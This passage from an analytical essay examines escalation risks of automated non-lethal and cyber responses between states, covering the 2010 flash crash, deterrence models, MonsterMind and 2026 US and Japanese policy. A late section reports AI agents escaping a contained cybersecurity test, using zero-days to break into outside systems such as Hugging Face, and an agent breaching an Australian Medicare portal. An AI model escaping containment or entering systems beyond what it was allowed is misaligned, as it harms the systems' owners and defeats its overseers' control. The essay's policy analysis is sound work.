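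Individual shares were in trouble for longer, partly because of other safety measures. Many trading firms had set their systems to pause when prices moved too far, so that staff could check whether the prices were real or the result of bad data. Some feared a "cataclysmic event" that they had not yet heard about. A significant number of firms withdrew from the market altogether. With so few buyers left, some shares sold for a penny, while others changed hands at $100,000. That evening, the exchanges agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier.

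The five-second halt applied to everyone at once and ended the first loop. The firms' separate pauses made the second crisis worse, because each firm that stopped left the others with fewer partners and more reason to worry. Similarly, if state A's system paused for a safety check in the middle of an exchange, state B might wonder what A was preparing.

The cause of the crash is still in dispute. CME Group (2010), which owns the Chicago exchange, testified within days that its markets had functioned properly and that it had found no erroneous trading there that contributed to the fall in share prices. In April 2015, as Scharre recounts, the US Justice Department indicted a London-based trader for manipulating the market with high-frequency algorithms. A senior CFTC official said the trader was significantly responsible for one of the conditions that led to the crash. Scharre reads several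 analyses as agreeing that automated trading at least made the crash worse. The case is therefore good evidence that interacting programs can amplify a shock, but not that they can create one. If the manipulation charge is right, the case also shows how an outsider could set off other people's programs, much as country C does in catalytic escalation.

### The "flash war" argument

Scharre treats the crash as a warning for armed forces. US regulators responded to it with "circuit breakers", which halt trading when a price moves too quickly, but he says that in war "there is no arbiter to call 'time out'". He called the military equivalent of the crash a "flash war" in Foreign Policy (2018). In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, he asked whether interactions could become so fast that they escalate in ways people struggle to control.

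The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law adds that human intervention may sometimes make an already volatile exchange worse by increasing uncertainty. The behavior of the traders whose systems had paused gives this some support.

The comparison with markets understates the danger in one respect, because a missile strike cannot be undone. In the 2010 flash crash, most share prices were back to normal by about 3 p.m., and the exchanges could cancel the worst trades.

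In other respects, the comparison with trading programs overstates the risk. Trading programs deal on linked markets all day, and each one reacts to prices that the others help to set. A defensive system reacts to another only if its sensors detect the other's act and one of its rules applies to that act. When A's program cuts the data link, B's software may only raise an alarm and wait for an engineer, in which case b is zero and there is no loop. Deeks's vehicles, by contrast, were close together and had a rule for each thing the other side did.

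The success of the five-second trading pause may not carry over to a naval standoff either. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an official advisory committee thought the pause had worked well on 6 May, but might be too short if a big news event were moving the market. A naval standoff involves real news, so pausing the programs would end the automatic part of the exchange but leave the dispute that made both governments nervous.

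### Where non-lethal loops stop, and where they do not

The most important difference is that a price can rise without limit, but a filter can block no more than all of the traffic. Suppose A's and B's filters each start by blocking a tenth of the traffic from the other country, and ab is 1.08 as before. After about 30 rounds they are blocking nearly all of it, and the formula stops applying because there is nothing left to block. Cutting the link also removes the contact through which the two programs were triggering each other's responses. Jamming has a similar limit because a jammer cannot exceed its full power.

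For this reason, many loops that only involve blocking or disconnecting will probably stop by themselves, but they may still stop at a dangerous point. B's government might ignore the loss of a tenth of its traffic with A but regard a complete cut as the start of something worse. At one round a second, the filters would go from cutting a tenth of the traffic to cutting all of it in half a minute, before most officials had heard about either.

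Deeks's scenario is more dangerous because the systems' rules make them respond to one kind of act with a more severe kind. Her fleets never repeat a step, so the condition ab > 1 does not apply. One sonar search, one spell of jamming and one set of warning shots were enough to trigger the missiles. Finding this risk in advance requires listing what triggers each system and how it responds, then checking whether any sequence leads from a harmless act to the use of a weapon. Changing one rule so that A's vehicles moved away when jammed would have broken this sequence, because B's rule about incoming fire would never have applied.

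A chain of automated responses can be much harder to see when it runs through several organizations. Suppose a program at a bank in country A disables the computer that an intrusion came from, and that computer turns out to help run a power station in country B. Protection equipment on B's grid might then disconnect a district. The bank's engineers would have known how their program responds to intrusions, and B's grid engineers would have known when their equipment disconnects a district, but probably nobody would have known both.

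A loop can also become dangerous after the programs have finished, when alarmed leaders take over. In the example of the two grids, ministers in A and B might learn within minutes of each other that every data connection between their countries is down, including some that their officials would have used to ask why. Like the traders, they would have to ask whether the information was real and whether something worse lay behind it. The filters could only block connections, but ministers can also send ships and aircraft. The traders could leave the market until they understood it, losing some business, whereas a government that fears an attack is coming may believe that waiting is the most dangerous thing it can do.

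## Automatic response as a deterrent, and the pressure to act first

A government might accept some risk of a runaway exchange if its automatic systems also discouraged rivals from attacking. The argument that automatic responses deter attacks is older than the technology and is partly sound. But these systems can also increase or reduce what a frightened government stands to gain by acting first.

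### Denial and punishment

Deterrence means persuading a rival not to act because the costs and risks would outweigh the benefits. *Beyond deterrence* (2023) follows the political scientist Glenn Snyder in distinguishing deterrence by punishment, which threatens costs larger than anything the attacker could gain, from deterrence by denial, which threatens to make the attack fail. In Schaub's (2009) account, a rival compares the expected value of complying with that of defiance. Denial reduces the benefits of defiance, while punishment raises its costs.

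Most automated non-lethal responses are meant as denial, but nearly all of them have a punitive version.

| Response | As denial | As punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking traffic | Drop the intruder's connection | Drop all traffic from the intruder's country |
| Disconnecting power | Isolate a compromised substation | Stop electricity exports to the rival |
| Rerouting supplies | Send fuel around a blocked port | Withhold goods the rival has ordered |
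| Jamming | Blind a sensor that is guiding an attack | Disrupt unrelated communications |
| Manoeuvring a satellite | Move out of reach | Move close to one of the rival's satellites |

As with the severed data link, the rival may not be able to tell which version it is facing.

Speed matters much more for denial than for punishment. A program that blocks an intrusion within milliseconds may defeat it, but one that takes an hour probably won't. A punishment hurts about as much if it comes a week later, and by then investigators may know who was responsible. So the case for automating punishment has to rest on making it certain rather than fast.

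There are other reasons to be wary of punishment. Despite its title, *Strategies of Coercion are Effective* (Borghard, 2021) finds that coercive strategies fail more often than they succeed and can raise the risk of inadvertent escalation. *Deterrence by denial in cyberspace* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2023) argues that the logic of punishment, which strategists took from nuclear deterrence, fits cyberspace badly. It recommends denial instead, through both better defences and operations against the attacker's cyber capabilities. Some of those operations would presumably take place inside the attacker's networks, where, as Buchanan argued, the attacker is unlikely to see them as defensive.

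### Tying one's own hands

Carrying out a punishment often hurts the punisher too. Suppose A threatens to stop selling electricity to B if B breaks into A's grid. A would lose the revenue, so B can reasonably expect A to find an excuse to do nothing. Schelling argues that a government in this position gains by giving up its freedom to choose. He advises leaving as little as possible to judgement when carrying out a threat, because the other side will count on any loophole it can see. His examples include two automatic, non-lethal devices. One is the time lock on a bank vault. The other is a truck with a sign warning that the driver cannot control the alarm and locks, so a robber gains nothing by threatening the driver.

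Software that stopped A's exports after an intrusion, with no override for ministers, would work in the same way. Automation makes denial faster and more reliable, but it isn't needed to make A's intent credible. A wants to keep intruders out of its grid anyway, so B has no reason to doubt that it will try.

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, Leys (2018) imagines an extreme military form of automatic deterrence. American autonomous weapons in South Korea would strike if enough North Korean troops crossed the border, and would cut off contact with their commanders at that moment so that nobody could call them back. Leys acknowledges the obvious flaw that a computer glitch or a large military exercise could start a war.

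Schelling also describes the "threat that leaves something to chance", in which a government deters by creating a situation that might get out of hand despite its best efforts. He compares the brink of war to a curved slope on which both sides are roped together and either may slip. By this reasoning, imperfect software could deter B even if nobody designed it to, because B would know that a crisis might set it off.

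An automatic response deters B only if B can reduce the danger by behaving better. If A's program trips mainly when B's operators probe the grid, B has a reason to stop probing. But if it trips whenever a router fails, B gains nothing from restraint, and the program adds risk without deterring anyone.

Schelling's mathematics shows how much misfiring a threat can bear. Suppose B gains 1 from a forbidden act that goes unpunished and loses X if A punishes it, and let p be the probability that A does. B does better to hold back when:

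p > 1 ÷ (1 + X)

A gains 1 if B holds back, but loses Y if the punishment goes off by mistake. If the chance of a mistake is a × p, so that a system readier to punish also misfires more often, the threat is worth making only when:

p < 1 ÷ [a × (1 + Y)]

With X = 4, Y = 9 and a = 0.2 (numbers invented for illustration), p has to lie between 0.2 and 0.5. A system that punished every offence, with p = 1, would deter B completely, but its misfires would leave A worse off than if it had made no threat. With a milder punishment, such that X and Y were both 1, a system that always responded would deter B and be worth having. Probably the best argument for automating non-lethal responses in particular is that a defender can tolerate occasional misfires.

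### Secret rules, published rules and machines that do not relent

All of this assumes that B knows what A's system will do. Schelling says that a side gives up flexibility needlessly if it makes a commitment its rival cannot see. The US National Security Agency's reported strike-back program could not have deterred anyone who had never heard of it. But the evidence that would convince a rival that the system will respond may also help the rival defeat it. Schelling mentions this dilemma in a footnote about weapons.

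The truck sign suggests a partial answer. Robbers learn from it that the driver cannot open the doors, but not how the alarm works. A could likewise announce that its grid isolates compromised substations, but keep the detection rules secret. B might not believe the announcement, since A could make it without having such a defence. Denial has an advantage here because an intruder who keeps failing learns about the defence from experience.

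Goldstein (2013), in *Cyber Weapons and International Stability*, blames the instability of cyber weapons partly on the lack of clear thresholds and partly on weak attribution. Publishing the rules would help with the first problem, but it would also let a rival stop just short of the line. Schelling points out that someone facing a single large threat can proceed in steps too small to trigger it. His remedy is to divide the threat as well, so that a man who means to kick a dog faces a modest punishment for each step he takes towards it. Software can do this more cheaply and consistently than any ministry, but it also produces a steady supply of small hostile acts that feed the loops between opposing systems.

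The hardest objection to answer is that an automatic response can still be carried out after deterrence has failed. Once B has done what the threat was meant to prevent, the threat has no purpose, and Schelling observes that both sides would then like to get out of it. Ministers can look for a way out, but a program will carry out the punishment unless someone has arranged for it not to. Leys describes a scenario in which American robotic submarines have orders to sink Chinese warships. Satellite links fail, the two governments agree a ceasefire, and a submarine that cannot receive the news sinks a cruiser. China breaks off the talks because the United States cannot deliver the peace it promised. In a RAND wargame, too, the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation.

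Blocking a connection is easier to undo than sinking a cruiser, and designers can make a block expire after an hour unless a person renews it. This answers much of the objection for non-lethal responses. It would not help if B pulled its operators out of A's network as a concession and A's software, still matching old traffic patterns, kept blocking B's hospitals and banks. B's leaders would conclude that concessions get them nothing.

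Schelling suggests that a risky threat may be safer the more automatic it is, because the other side has less reason to prolong the danger in the hope that its opponent will back down. This holds only if the other side believes the threat and can comply in time.

### When striking first pays

Deterrence can also fail when a government that would prefer peace attacks because it thinks it is about to be attacked. In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, Ellsberg (1960) worked out the condition under which this happens. He was writing about nuclear war, but the arithmetic applies to any attack that works better when it comes first, including an attempt to disable a rival's networks.

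Suppose B believes there is a probability q that A is about to strike. Let W be the value to B of continued peace, F the value of striking first and S the value of being struck first, with W the best of the three and S the worst. If B waits, it can expect:

q × S + (1 − q) × W

If B strikes, it gets F. Striking is better when F is greater than the value of waiting, which rearranges to:

q > (W − F) ÷ (W − S)

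Ellsberg calls this limit the "critical risk". Here it is for several sets of invented values:

| Illustrative case | W | F | S | B strikes first if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | −40 | −100 | 0.40 |
| B depends on vulnerable systems | 0 | −40 | −200 | 0.20 |
| Automatic defence limits the damage to B | 0 | −40 | −50 | 0.80 |
| Automatic defence protects A | 0 | −70 | −100 | 0.70 |
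| Peace has become painful for B | −20 | −40 | −100 | 0.25 |

At the starting point, B loses 40 by starting a war and still prefers to start one if it thinks an attack is more likely than 40%. If B's forces come to depend on networks that A could knock out in the first minute, the limit halves. If automatic defences would keep those networks running, it doubles. In the earlier example, an outage during a crisis raised the probability that A was hostile to 0.75. If B's leaders treated that figure as q, they would strike in every case except the one where automatic defence protected them. (They would be making a mistake, because a hostile government is not necessarily about to attack.)

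The third row is less reassuring than it looks, because a defence that absorbs A's first blow would also absorb A's retaliation, making it less damaging for B to start a war. If F improved from −40 to −20 while S improved to −50, the limit would be 20 ÷ 50, or 0.4, its original value. Ellsberg therefore favours measures that protect a state's ability to retaliate without making its own first strike much more effective, which in 1960 meant missiles on submarines. He contrasts these with slow, unprotected missiles based in Europe. Those would have done the Soviet Union great harm in an American first strike, but a Soviet surprise attack could have destroyed most of them, so they gave Moscow a reason to strike first.

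Automated systems fall on both sides of this line. A program that isolates A's own substations makes attacking A less rewarding without harming B. A strike-back program that could disable B's command network within seconds resembles the missiles in Europe, especially if B could delete it by acting first. The program's speed adds to the pressure on B to act first, because B may doubt that it could still act after waiting for better evidence.

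The model leaves out a lot, including options for B beyond the two it considers. B could unplug its vulnerable systems, which would improve S without attacking anyone, though A might see this as preparation for an attack. Ellsberg also warns that a government may act on impulse, or subordinates may act without authority, regardless of the calculation. He describes the framework as "a machine for asking useful questions", which seems about right.

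### When each side fears the other's fear

So far q has been fixed, but B's estimate of an attack should depend partly on how frightened A is of B. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether such fears could multiply until two states that both wanted peace attacked each other. In the version in his 1960 book, a householder with a gun meets an armed burglar at night. Both would like the burglar to leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

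In Schelling's first model, calculating players don't drift into war through mounting suspicion if they know how likely each side is to attack through error or irrationality. He gives peace a value of 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being the victim −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. If the probability of an attack through error or irrationality is 0.2 for both sides, they wait, and their fears don't make an attack more likely. If it is 0.8 for one side and 0.2 for the other, both attack at once. The side with the lower probability attacks in self-defence, and the other attacks because it expects this. Both sides switch from waiting to attacking when either one's probability rises above 0.5.

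In Schelling's second model, two governments each rely on an imperfect warning system that can launch a response. A more sensitive setting catches more real attacks but also produces more false alarms. If A becomes more afraid, it raises its system's sensitivity, which makes an accidental attack on B more likely, so B raises its own. The settings level off only if the product of the two sides' reactions is less than 1, the same form of condition that governed the exchange between A's and B's programs. Here, though, the danger can grow without either side firing anything, as each government adjusts its equipment in response to the other's adjustments.

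Even where the settings level off, both sides are worse off than if they had agreed on lower ones. Schelling doubts that they could enforce such an agreement, because it would have to cover the criteria for future decisions, which inspectors cannot see by looking at the hardware. Verification is even harder with software, because an operator can change a threshold in seconds and change it back before an inspection.

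Schelling's model concerns false alarms that start wars. If a false alarm only cuts a data link, each turn of the cycle does far less harm, and there is more time to notice the pattern. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling calls for nuclear forces that can respond with care and control, rather than more quickly, and, perhaps most important, that can survive an attack and therefore wait.

### Small provocations under a stable peace

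The stability-instability paradox is the idea that success at preventing a major war may encourage smaller clashes. If both sides are sure that neither will start a nuclear war, each may feel safer using limited force. The idea is usually credited to Snyder, and Yamashita, in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, treats it as part of Snyder's theory, alongside denial and punishment. Lindsay and Gartzke revisit it for computer networks in *Coercion through Cyberspace*. For automation, the paradox implies that defences good enough to rule out a crippling attack might lead to more probing, jamming and interference below that level.

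Schelling's slope is the best reply to the paradox. If any limited clash could grow into a large one, low-level conflict is never entirely safe, and a cautious government will hold back there too. How strongly the paradox applies depends on how likely leaders think such escalation is.

An essay on The Forge, an Australian defence website, argues that uncrewed systems make leaders careless because no pilot's life is at stake. It cites an Iranian drone that flew from Syria into Israeli airspace in February 2018. Israel shot down the drone and bombed the base it came from. Syrian missiles brought down an Israeli F-16 during the raid, and Israel then struck Syrian air defences and positions near Damascus. The essay infers that Iran would not have risked a crewed aircraft, which is plausible but a guess. People decided on every important step, so the case is better evidence about uncrewed aircraft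 than about automatic responses.

However, some evidence suggests that losing a machine provokes less anger. The same essay reports that players in Erik Lin-Greenberg's wargames retaliated less aggressively for a lost drone than for a lost crewed aircraft. Leys reconciles the two findings by suggesting that autonomous patrols may make crises more likely but less dangerous.

Both camps can cite the crisis of June 2019, when Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump called off airstrikes that might have killed about 150 people and approved a cyber operation against Iranian systems instead. The Forge argues that Iran misjudged how strongly Washington would react to losing a drone, and that the conflict spread into another domain. Healey and Jervis stress that the cyber operation replaced the airstrikes and that Iran, as Washington expected, did not respond violently. Their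 reading of the outcome seems stronger, since the alternative was airstrikes.

They do not think this would always hold. Writing in 2020, they found no case of a state answering another state's cyberattack with military force, and they describe cyber capabilities as a pressure valve in calm periods. In an acute crisis they expect the opposite, with more room for provocation and mistakes. They also say they are usually pessimists, because in their view cyber aggression has risen over twenty years without falling back.

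In 2019 the cyber option helped because the president could choose it instead of something worse. An automatic response removes that choice. If American software had disrupted Iranian networks within seconds of the drone's loss, the milder option would have been used before the president's advisers met, and anyone who wanted a further response would have had to consider the airstrikes.

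## Cyber defences that act on their own

Most automatic responses in computer networks affect only the defender's own machines, and foreign governments never learn of them. Responses that reach into other countries are rarer, and, judging by public evidence, humans still approve them. But in 2026 the United States and Japan authorized more cross-border operations, and an American company's AI agents broke into outside systems without anyone's approval.

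### From detection to execution

An intruder who has taken over one office computer at A's grid operator will often try to reach the rest of the network by stealing a password from the computer's memory. When a technician logs on to a Windows machine remotely, the machine may keep a scrambled copy of the password, called a hash, which many other machines will accept in place of the password. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie*, by the researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, uses this theft to explain how a small intrusion becomes a large one.

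An automatic defence handles the theft in four stages. First, a program on the computer detects that something is reading the part of memory that holds the hashes. Another program then scores how likely the event is to be an attack, based on factors such as the time of day and the user's normal habits. Next, the system uses the score to select an action from a playbook, a set of rules that pairs levels of suspicion with permitted actions. Finally, it executes the action, which might be to cut the computer off from the network and lock the technician's account.

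Scoring is difficult because attacks make up a tiny share of what happens on a network. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one event in 100,000 is malicious, and that a detector catches 99% of malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. In ten million events, it would catch 99 of the 100 malicious ones but also flag about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about 1% of its alarms would be real. Some alerts are much more reliable. MalwareTech regards alerts about stolen hashes as almost always genuine, because ordinary users don't set them off by accident, and complains that organizations still put them in the same queue as everything else.

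In many organizations, people handle everything after detection. An analyst checks the alert and declares an incident, other departments discuss what to do, and somebody removes the intruder. This can take days. The security company CrowdStrike, cited by MalwareTech, found that criminal intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to get from their first foothold to a second machine or a more powerful account. The fastest took 27 seconds. If removal takes half an hour, the average intruder will already have moved beyond the first foothold, even if detection took only milliseconds.

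According to MalwareTech, the delay occurs because organizations hesitate to disrupt users by locking an account or shutting down a machine. Automation could therefore save time mostly in choosing and carrying out the action, which are also the stages that another country might notice.

### How far each response reaches

| Response | Where it takes effect | Who abroad may notice | What the defender has to be right about |
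|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate one's own machine | Inside the defender's network | Nobody, unless the machine served foreign users | The machine is compromised |
| Block foreign traffic | At the edge of the defender's network | People and companies that lose the connection | The traffic is harmful |
| Deceive the intruder | Inside the defender's network, then wherever the false data goes | The intruder, on discovering the trick | The user is an intruder |
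| Act on a computer abroad | In another country | The computer's owner, its hosting company and perhaps the government | This computer is the source, and disabling it will not hurt anyone else |

The order is only approximate. A's program was isolating A's own equipment when it cut the data link, but B's control room noticed at once because it depended on the readings. The effects of blocking also vary widely. If A's filter drops traffic from a single address in B, one person may have trouble loading a website, but if it drops all traffic from B, banks and ministries will be calling B's government within minutes.

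Deception takes the longest to become visible. A defender might leave decoy files for an intruder to steal, or steer the intruder into a fake copy of the network. The White House's *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026) promises AI tools to "detect, divert, and deceive threat actors". If the intruder works for B's intelligence service, the false data may end up in a briefing for B's leaders. A program that invented convincing plans of A's power grid to waste an intruder's time could therefore mislead B about what A is able or preparing to do, and A's diplomats would not know there was anything to correct.

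The fourth response needs much stronger evidence than the others. Under the earlier rule for deciding whether to respond, a defender should act when the probability P of being right exceeds N ÷ (L + N), where L is the harm that acting would prevent and N is the harm of acting wrongly. Suppose L is 50. If N is 1 for wrongly isolating an office computer, the defender should isolate it when P exceeds about 2%. If N is 500 for disabling the wrong computer abroad, P must exceed about 91%.

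P is also harder to raise when the target is abroad. A defender who is 95% sure that an attack is real, and 80% sure of its source, is only 76% sure that disabling the source computer would be right. Once the defender has isolated the infected machine, there may be little harm left to prevent, and if L falls from 50 to 5, P has to exceed 99%. The case for letting software act without approval is therefore strong for a defender's own machines and very weak for anyone else's.

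### MonsterMind and forged origins

The best-known automatic cyber response is MonsterMind, which may never have existed in working form. Wired magazine reported in 2014 that the US National Security Agency was developing the program. According to the AFP report in SecurityWeek, *NSA Has New Cyberwarfare Tool, Snowden Documents Show*, it would search internet traffic for the early stages of a foreign cyberattack and respond automatically.

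The account relies on Wired's interviews with Edward Snowden, the former NSA contractor, and on documents he had leaked, which the magazine reviewed. The NSA declined to comment. AFP described a tool under development and did not specify whether the automatic response would block an attack or strike at its source. Snowden evidently meant a strike. He warned Wired that attackers often route their traffic through innocent countries and can fake its origin, so someone in China could make an attack seem to come from Russia, "and then we end up shooting back at a Russian hospital."

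An attacker can fake the origin of an attack in two ways. The first is to falsify the source address, which the sender fills in on every packet of data. Replies then go to the false address, so this method suits crude floods of traffic better than break-ins, which usually need a two-way connection. For a break-in, the attacker can first take over a computer in a third country, such as one in a hospital, and work through it. Better tracing solves the problem of false addresses, but even a perfect trace of this second kind of attack would lead to the hospital, because its computer really is sending the traffic. Recorded Future's *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026) reports that 99.4% of the attack packets Japanese agencies observed had foreign source addresses, but those addresses are weak evidence of who was behind the attacks.

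An automatic counterattack would give a third country, C, an easy way to start a quarrel between A and B. In Lin's case of catalytic escalation, C had to fool A's government. Here C only has to take over a computer in B and use it to trigger A's program. The program then disables the computer, and B's investigators correctly trace the damage to A, even though C staged the attack that triggered it.

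James Johnson discusses the worst version of this in *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* (2021). He recalls Cold War strategists' worry that a small or new nuclear power might deliberately set off a war between the United States and the Soviet Union and escape unharmed. No such war occurred, but Johnson thinks the danger is growing because third parties now have cheap ways to manipulate what leaders see in a crisis, and because people overloaded with information fall back on quick, intuitive judgements.

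His example is from 2016, when a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack. Pakistan's defence minister reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan had nuclear weapons too. Israel's defence ministry then said the report was fiction.

No automatic system was involved, so the episode mainly shows that an official can react to a forgery as thoughtlessly as a program. But the minister only tweeted, and a denial ended the matter. Johnson also concedes that attacking the satellites and radars that warn of a nuclear strike is probably beyond less sophisticated groups, although he expects AI to make it easier. People would have to make a long series of bad decisions for a disabled hospital computer to lead to nuclear war. It is much more plausible that C could use A's software to spoil a negotiation or break a ceasefire.

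### American policy in 2026

The US cyber strategy of 6 March 2026 is addressed to adversaries as well as Americans, so it is partly an attempt at deterrence. In it, the Trump administration promises to defeat adversaries "before they breach our networks and systems" and says "We will not confine our responses to the 'cyber' realm." The administration also plans to adopt agentic AI "in ways that securely scale network defense and disruption".

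Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* reads that last phrase as a shift from treating AI as a security tool to treating agents as instruments of both defence and offensive disruption. This seems right as a statement of ambition, but the strategy is a short list of aims. It gives no agent permission to act abroad and does not specify which actions need a person's approval. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) finds that each of the strategy's six pillars mirrors earlier policy. A rival could not learn from this text what would trigger an American response or what form it would take.

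President Trump set out more detailed rules on 12 August in a memorandum, the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026). It creates a programme in which vetted American companies may spy on foreign criminal groups' computers, and disrupt or destroy them, under federal control. The main limits are these:

- Two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security, have to review every operation and approve it in writing before a company acts.
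- The directors may not approve an operation likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or to amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law.
- A company that finds it has gone beyond what the directors approved has to stop and report it immediately.
- The departments may require each company to post a bond of at least $1 million, which it loses if it breaks its contract.

A person approves each of these operations, so they are not automated responses. The ban on operations likely to cause deaths sets a fairly clear non-lethal limit, but it still allows a great deal of damage, and it is difficult to predict whether an operation will stay within it. For example, disabling a criminal group's rented server could affect other customers of the same hosting company, possibly including a clinic.

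The definition of a target carries more risk of escalation. A group qualifies if it commits cybercrime against American interests and is not part of a foreign government or "wholly operated" under one's direction. Officials are to assume that a group has no such connection unless clear intelligence shows one. Some governments tolerate criminal hackers or use them part-time, and such a group could be a lawful target. An American company might then attack people whom B's intelligence service regards as its own, while Washington sincerely called the operation crime-fighting. Coker's *Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026) reports that the memorandum prompted warnings about escalation and attribution. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* describes a hardened American posture and says that key details are missing.

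The role of AI is also unspecified. The memorandum tells officials to automate parts of the programme where appropriate, and Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* points out that nothing in it excludes AI agents from the operations themselves. Because an approval covers a whole operation, a company's agent might take thousands of steps under one approval, choosing among machines that neither director had heard of. Nobody would approve those steps as they happened, so they would be automated in the sense used here, even though the operation as a whole would not be. The article recommends first testing agents in simulated networks, limiting them to a narrower set of targets and giving operators a way to shut them down.

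### Japan's active cyber defence

Japan's parliament passed two statutes in May 2025 that allow the police and the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military, to enter a server used for an attack and disable it before any damage occurs. The powers took effect on 1 October 2026. Japan has published its rules for using them, whereas in other countries such powers used to belong mainly to secretive agencies.

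Japan's rules on access and neutralisation measures put people in charge of the last step. Under the Cabinet Secretariat's text of the amending statute, the head of the National Police Agency designates officers with the necessary knowledge and ability to carry out the measures. In its *Guidelines on the Operation of Access and Neutralisation Measures*, Japan's National Security Council (2025) expects many of the targets to be abroad, since most attacks on Japan come from there. The Council describes a typical case as a campaign of repeated attacks by one actor on the government or critical infrastructure, and undertakes to deliberate on the response policy itself.

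The Cabinet Secretariat's outline of the bills provides for automation at an earlier stage, where software would sort communications data. It also provides for an independent body to review the collection of data in advance. Recorded Future notes that the powers to collect this data do not take effect until November 2027. For more than a year, Japan will therefore be able to disable foreign computers without the data it intended to use to find them.

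Japan's National Cybersecurity Office (2025) says the two statutes are meant to deal with serious cyberattacks that fall short of an armed attack. Self-defence, the usual justification for using force on another state's territory, may therefore not be available. In *The Introduction of "Active Cyber Defence" and Its Assessment under International Law*, written for the defence ministry's research institute, Yamaguchi (2025) says governments disagree about which cyber operations violate sovereignty. Some could conclude that Japan had violated theirs. He thinks Japan could justify a measure as a countermeasure against an earlier wrong or as a necessity in an emergency. He recommends plans with graduated steps, testing to limit the effects, and some public disclosure.

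Japanese officials have not always described the law so carefully. On the day the powers took effect, *"Active Cyber Defence" Begins Today* (TV Asahi News, 2026) quoted a senior administration figure who compared them to the ability to strike enemy bases. A rival government could cite the statute to argue that Japan was doing police work, or the official's comparison to argue that it was preparing for war.

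Political pressure has since grown. By late October, Japan's government was presenting the disabling of attackers' computers as an answer to the rising number of attacks (Ziegler, 2026, *Japans Regierung kündigt harte Maßnahmen gegen Cyberangriffe an*). On 6 November, Prime Minister Takaichi ordered a revision of the law, which had only just come into force. According to a Phoenix News (2026) report on Japan's ten-billion-yen plan against hackers, a new official team will use AI against them.

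At least one of October's attacks looked like ordinary crime, since hackers demanded $1 million from the internet company GMO. But Yuichiro Tamaki, who leads an opposition party, wanted Japan on something close to a war footing, and pointed out that cyberattacks on private organizations had preceded Russia's invasion of Ukraine. He may be right to be cautious, but his argument also shows how an earlier war can change how people interpret a theft of customer data.

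### AI agents that broke in without orders

In two incidents in 2026, agents entered other people's systems without anyone's approval, which neither country's policy allows. Both incidents involved OpenAI models, and neither was a state response.

In July, a group of OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test escaped the closed environment that the company had built to contain them. They found and used numerous zero-days, which are flaws unknown to a program's makers, and broke into outside organizations' systems. The case is usually named after one of them, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Just Security describes the break-in, which OpenAI had taken steps to prevent, as the "dogged pursuit of a narrow evaluation task".

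Information Age reported the other incident in November, in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. In June, an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and the government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned formal investigations of OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic, whose agents had also broken out of tests.

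Both reactions were calm and treated the matter as a company's failure. It probably helped that Australia is an American ally and that there was no crisis at the time. If the portal had belonged to a rival of the United States, that country's investigators might have found an American company's software in a government system in June and gone three months without an explanation, by which time even an honest one would have looked like an excuse.

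These incidents may make the next accident easier to explain, because governments now know that agents do break into systems without orders. But a government can also cite the same incidents to pass off a deliberate intrusion as an accident.

### The record of restraint

The main reason to doubt that any of this will lead to war is that so little has happened so far. The political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness collected data on cyber incidents between rival states from 2001 to 2011 and found them in only 20 of 126 pairs of rivals. Most of the incidents were minor. Erica and Shawn Lonergan reach a similar conclusion in *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace*. They argue that cyber operations take long preparation, have limited effects that are hard to predict, and are often secret enough for the victim to ignore.

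This record includes many fast attacks. In 2003, the SQL Slammer worm doubled the number of machines it had infected every 8.5 seconds and reached almost every vulnerable machine in under ten minutes. NotPetya, which Russia released in 2017, also spread by itself and did billions of dollars of damage around the world, but no state treated it as grounds for war. However, the governments that had to respond to these attacks took weeks or months to do so, and there is no known case in which two states' systems responded to each other at high speed.

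Whether the restraint lasts depends on which of its causes automation removes. *When AI Runs the Operations* summarizes a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy on "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents", which would carry out by themselves campaigns that now take tens of experienced hackers several months and at least a million dollars. According to the report, such agents could be feasible before the end of the decade if current trends continue.

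Such agents would remove much of the need for preparation. The article cites research by Jon Bateman, of the Carnegie Endowment, which found that Russian hackers used up their best tools and access within weeks of the invasion of Ukraine and turned to cruder methods. Restraint may have come partly from a shortage of skilled people, which agents would relieve.

The article warns of inadvertent nuclear escalation. It does not predict that governments will become more willing to start a war on purpose. More operations would reach military networks, and agents can fail in ways that their operators understand less well than the failures of older tools. An agent might spread from a conventional military network into one that also carries nuclear orders, or the other side might think it was trying to. According to the article, past operations rarely escalated partly because human operators could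 pause or abort an operation that was going wrong.

The paper presents this as an unlikely event with very high stakes, which is fair, since there is no case to test it on. The argument is mainly about agents that attack, and it applies to defensive programs only if they pursue an intruder into the intruder's own network.

Automatic responses also weaken the Lonergans' last explanation, that victims can ignore an attack. A's ministers can say nothing about an intrusion they learn of privately, but once A's software has blocked half of B's traffic, B and the companies that lost their connections know that A has noticed.

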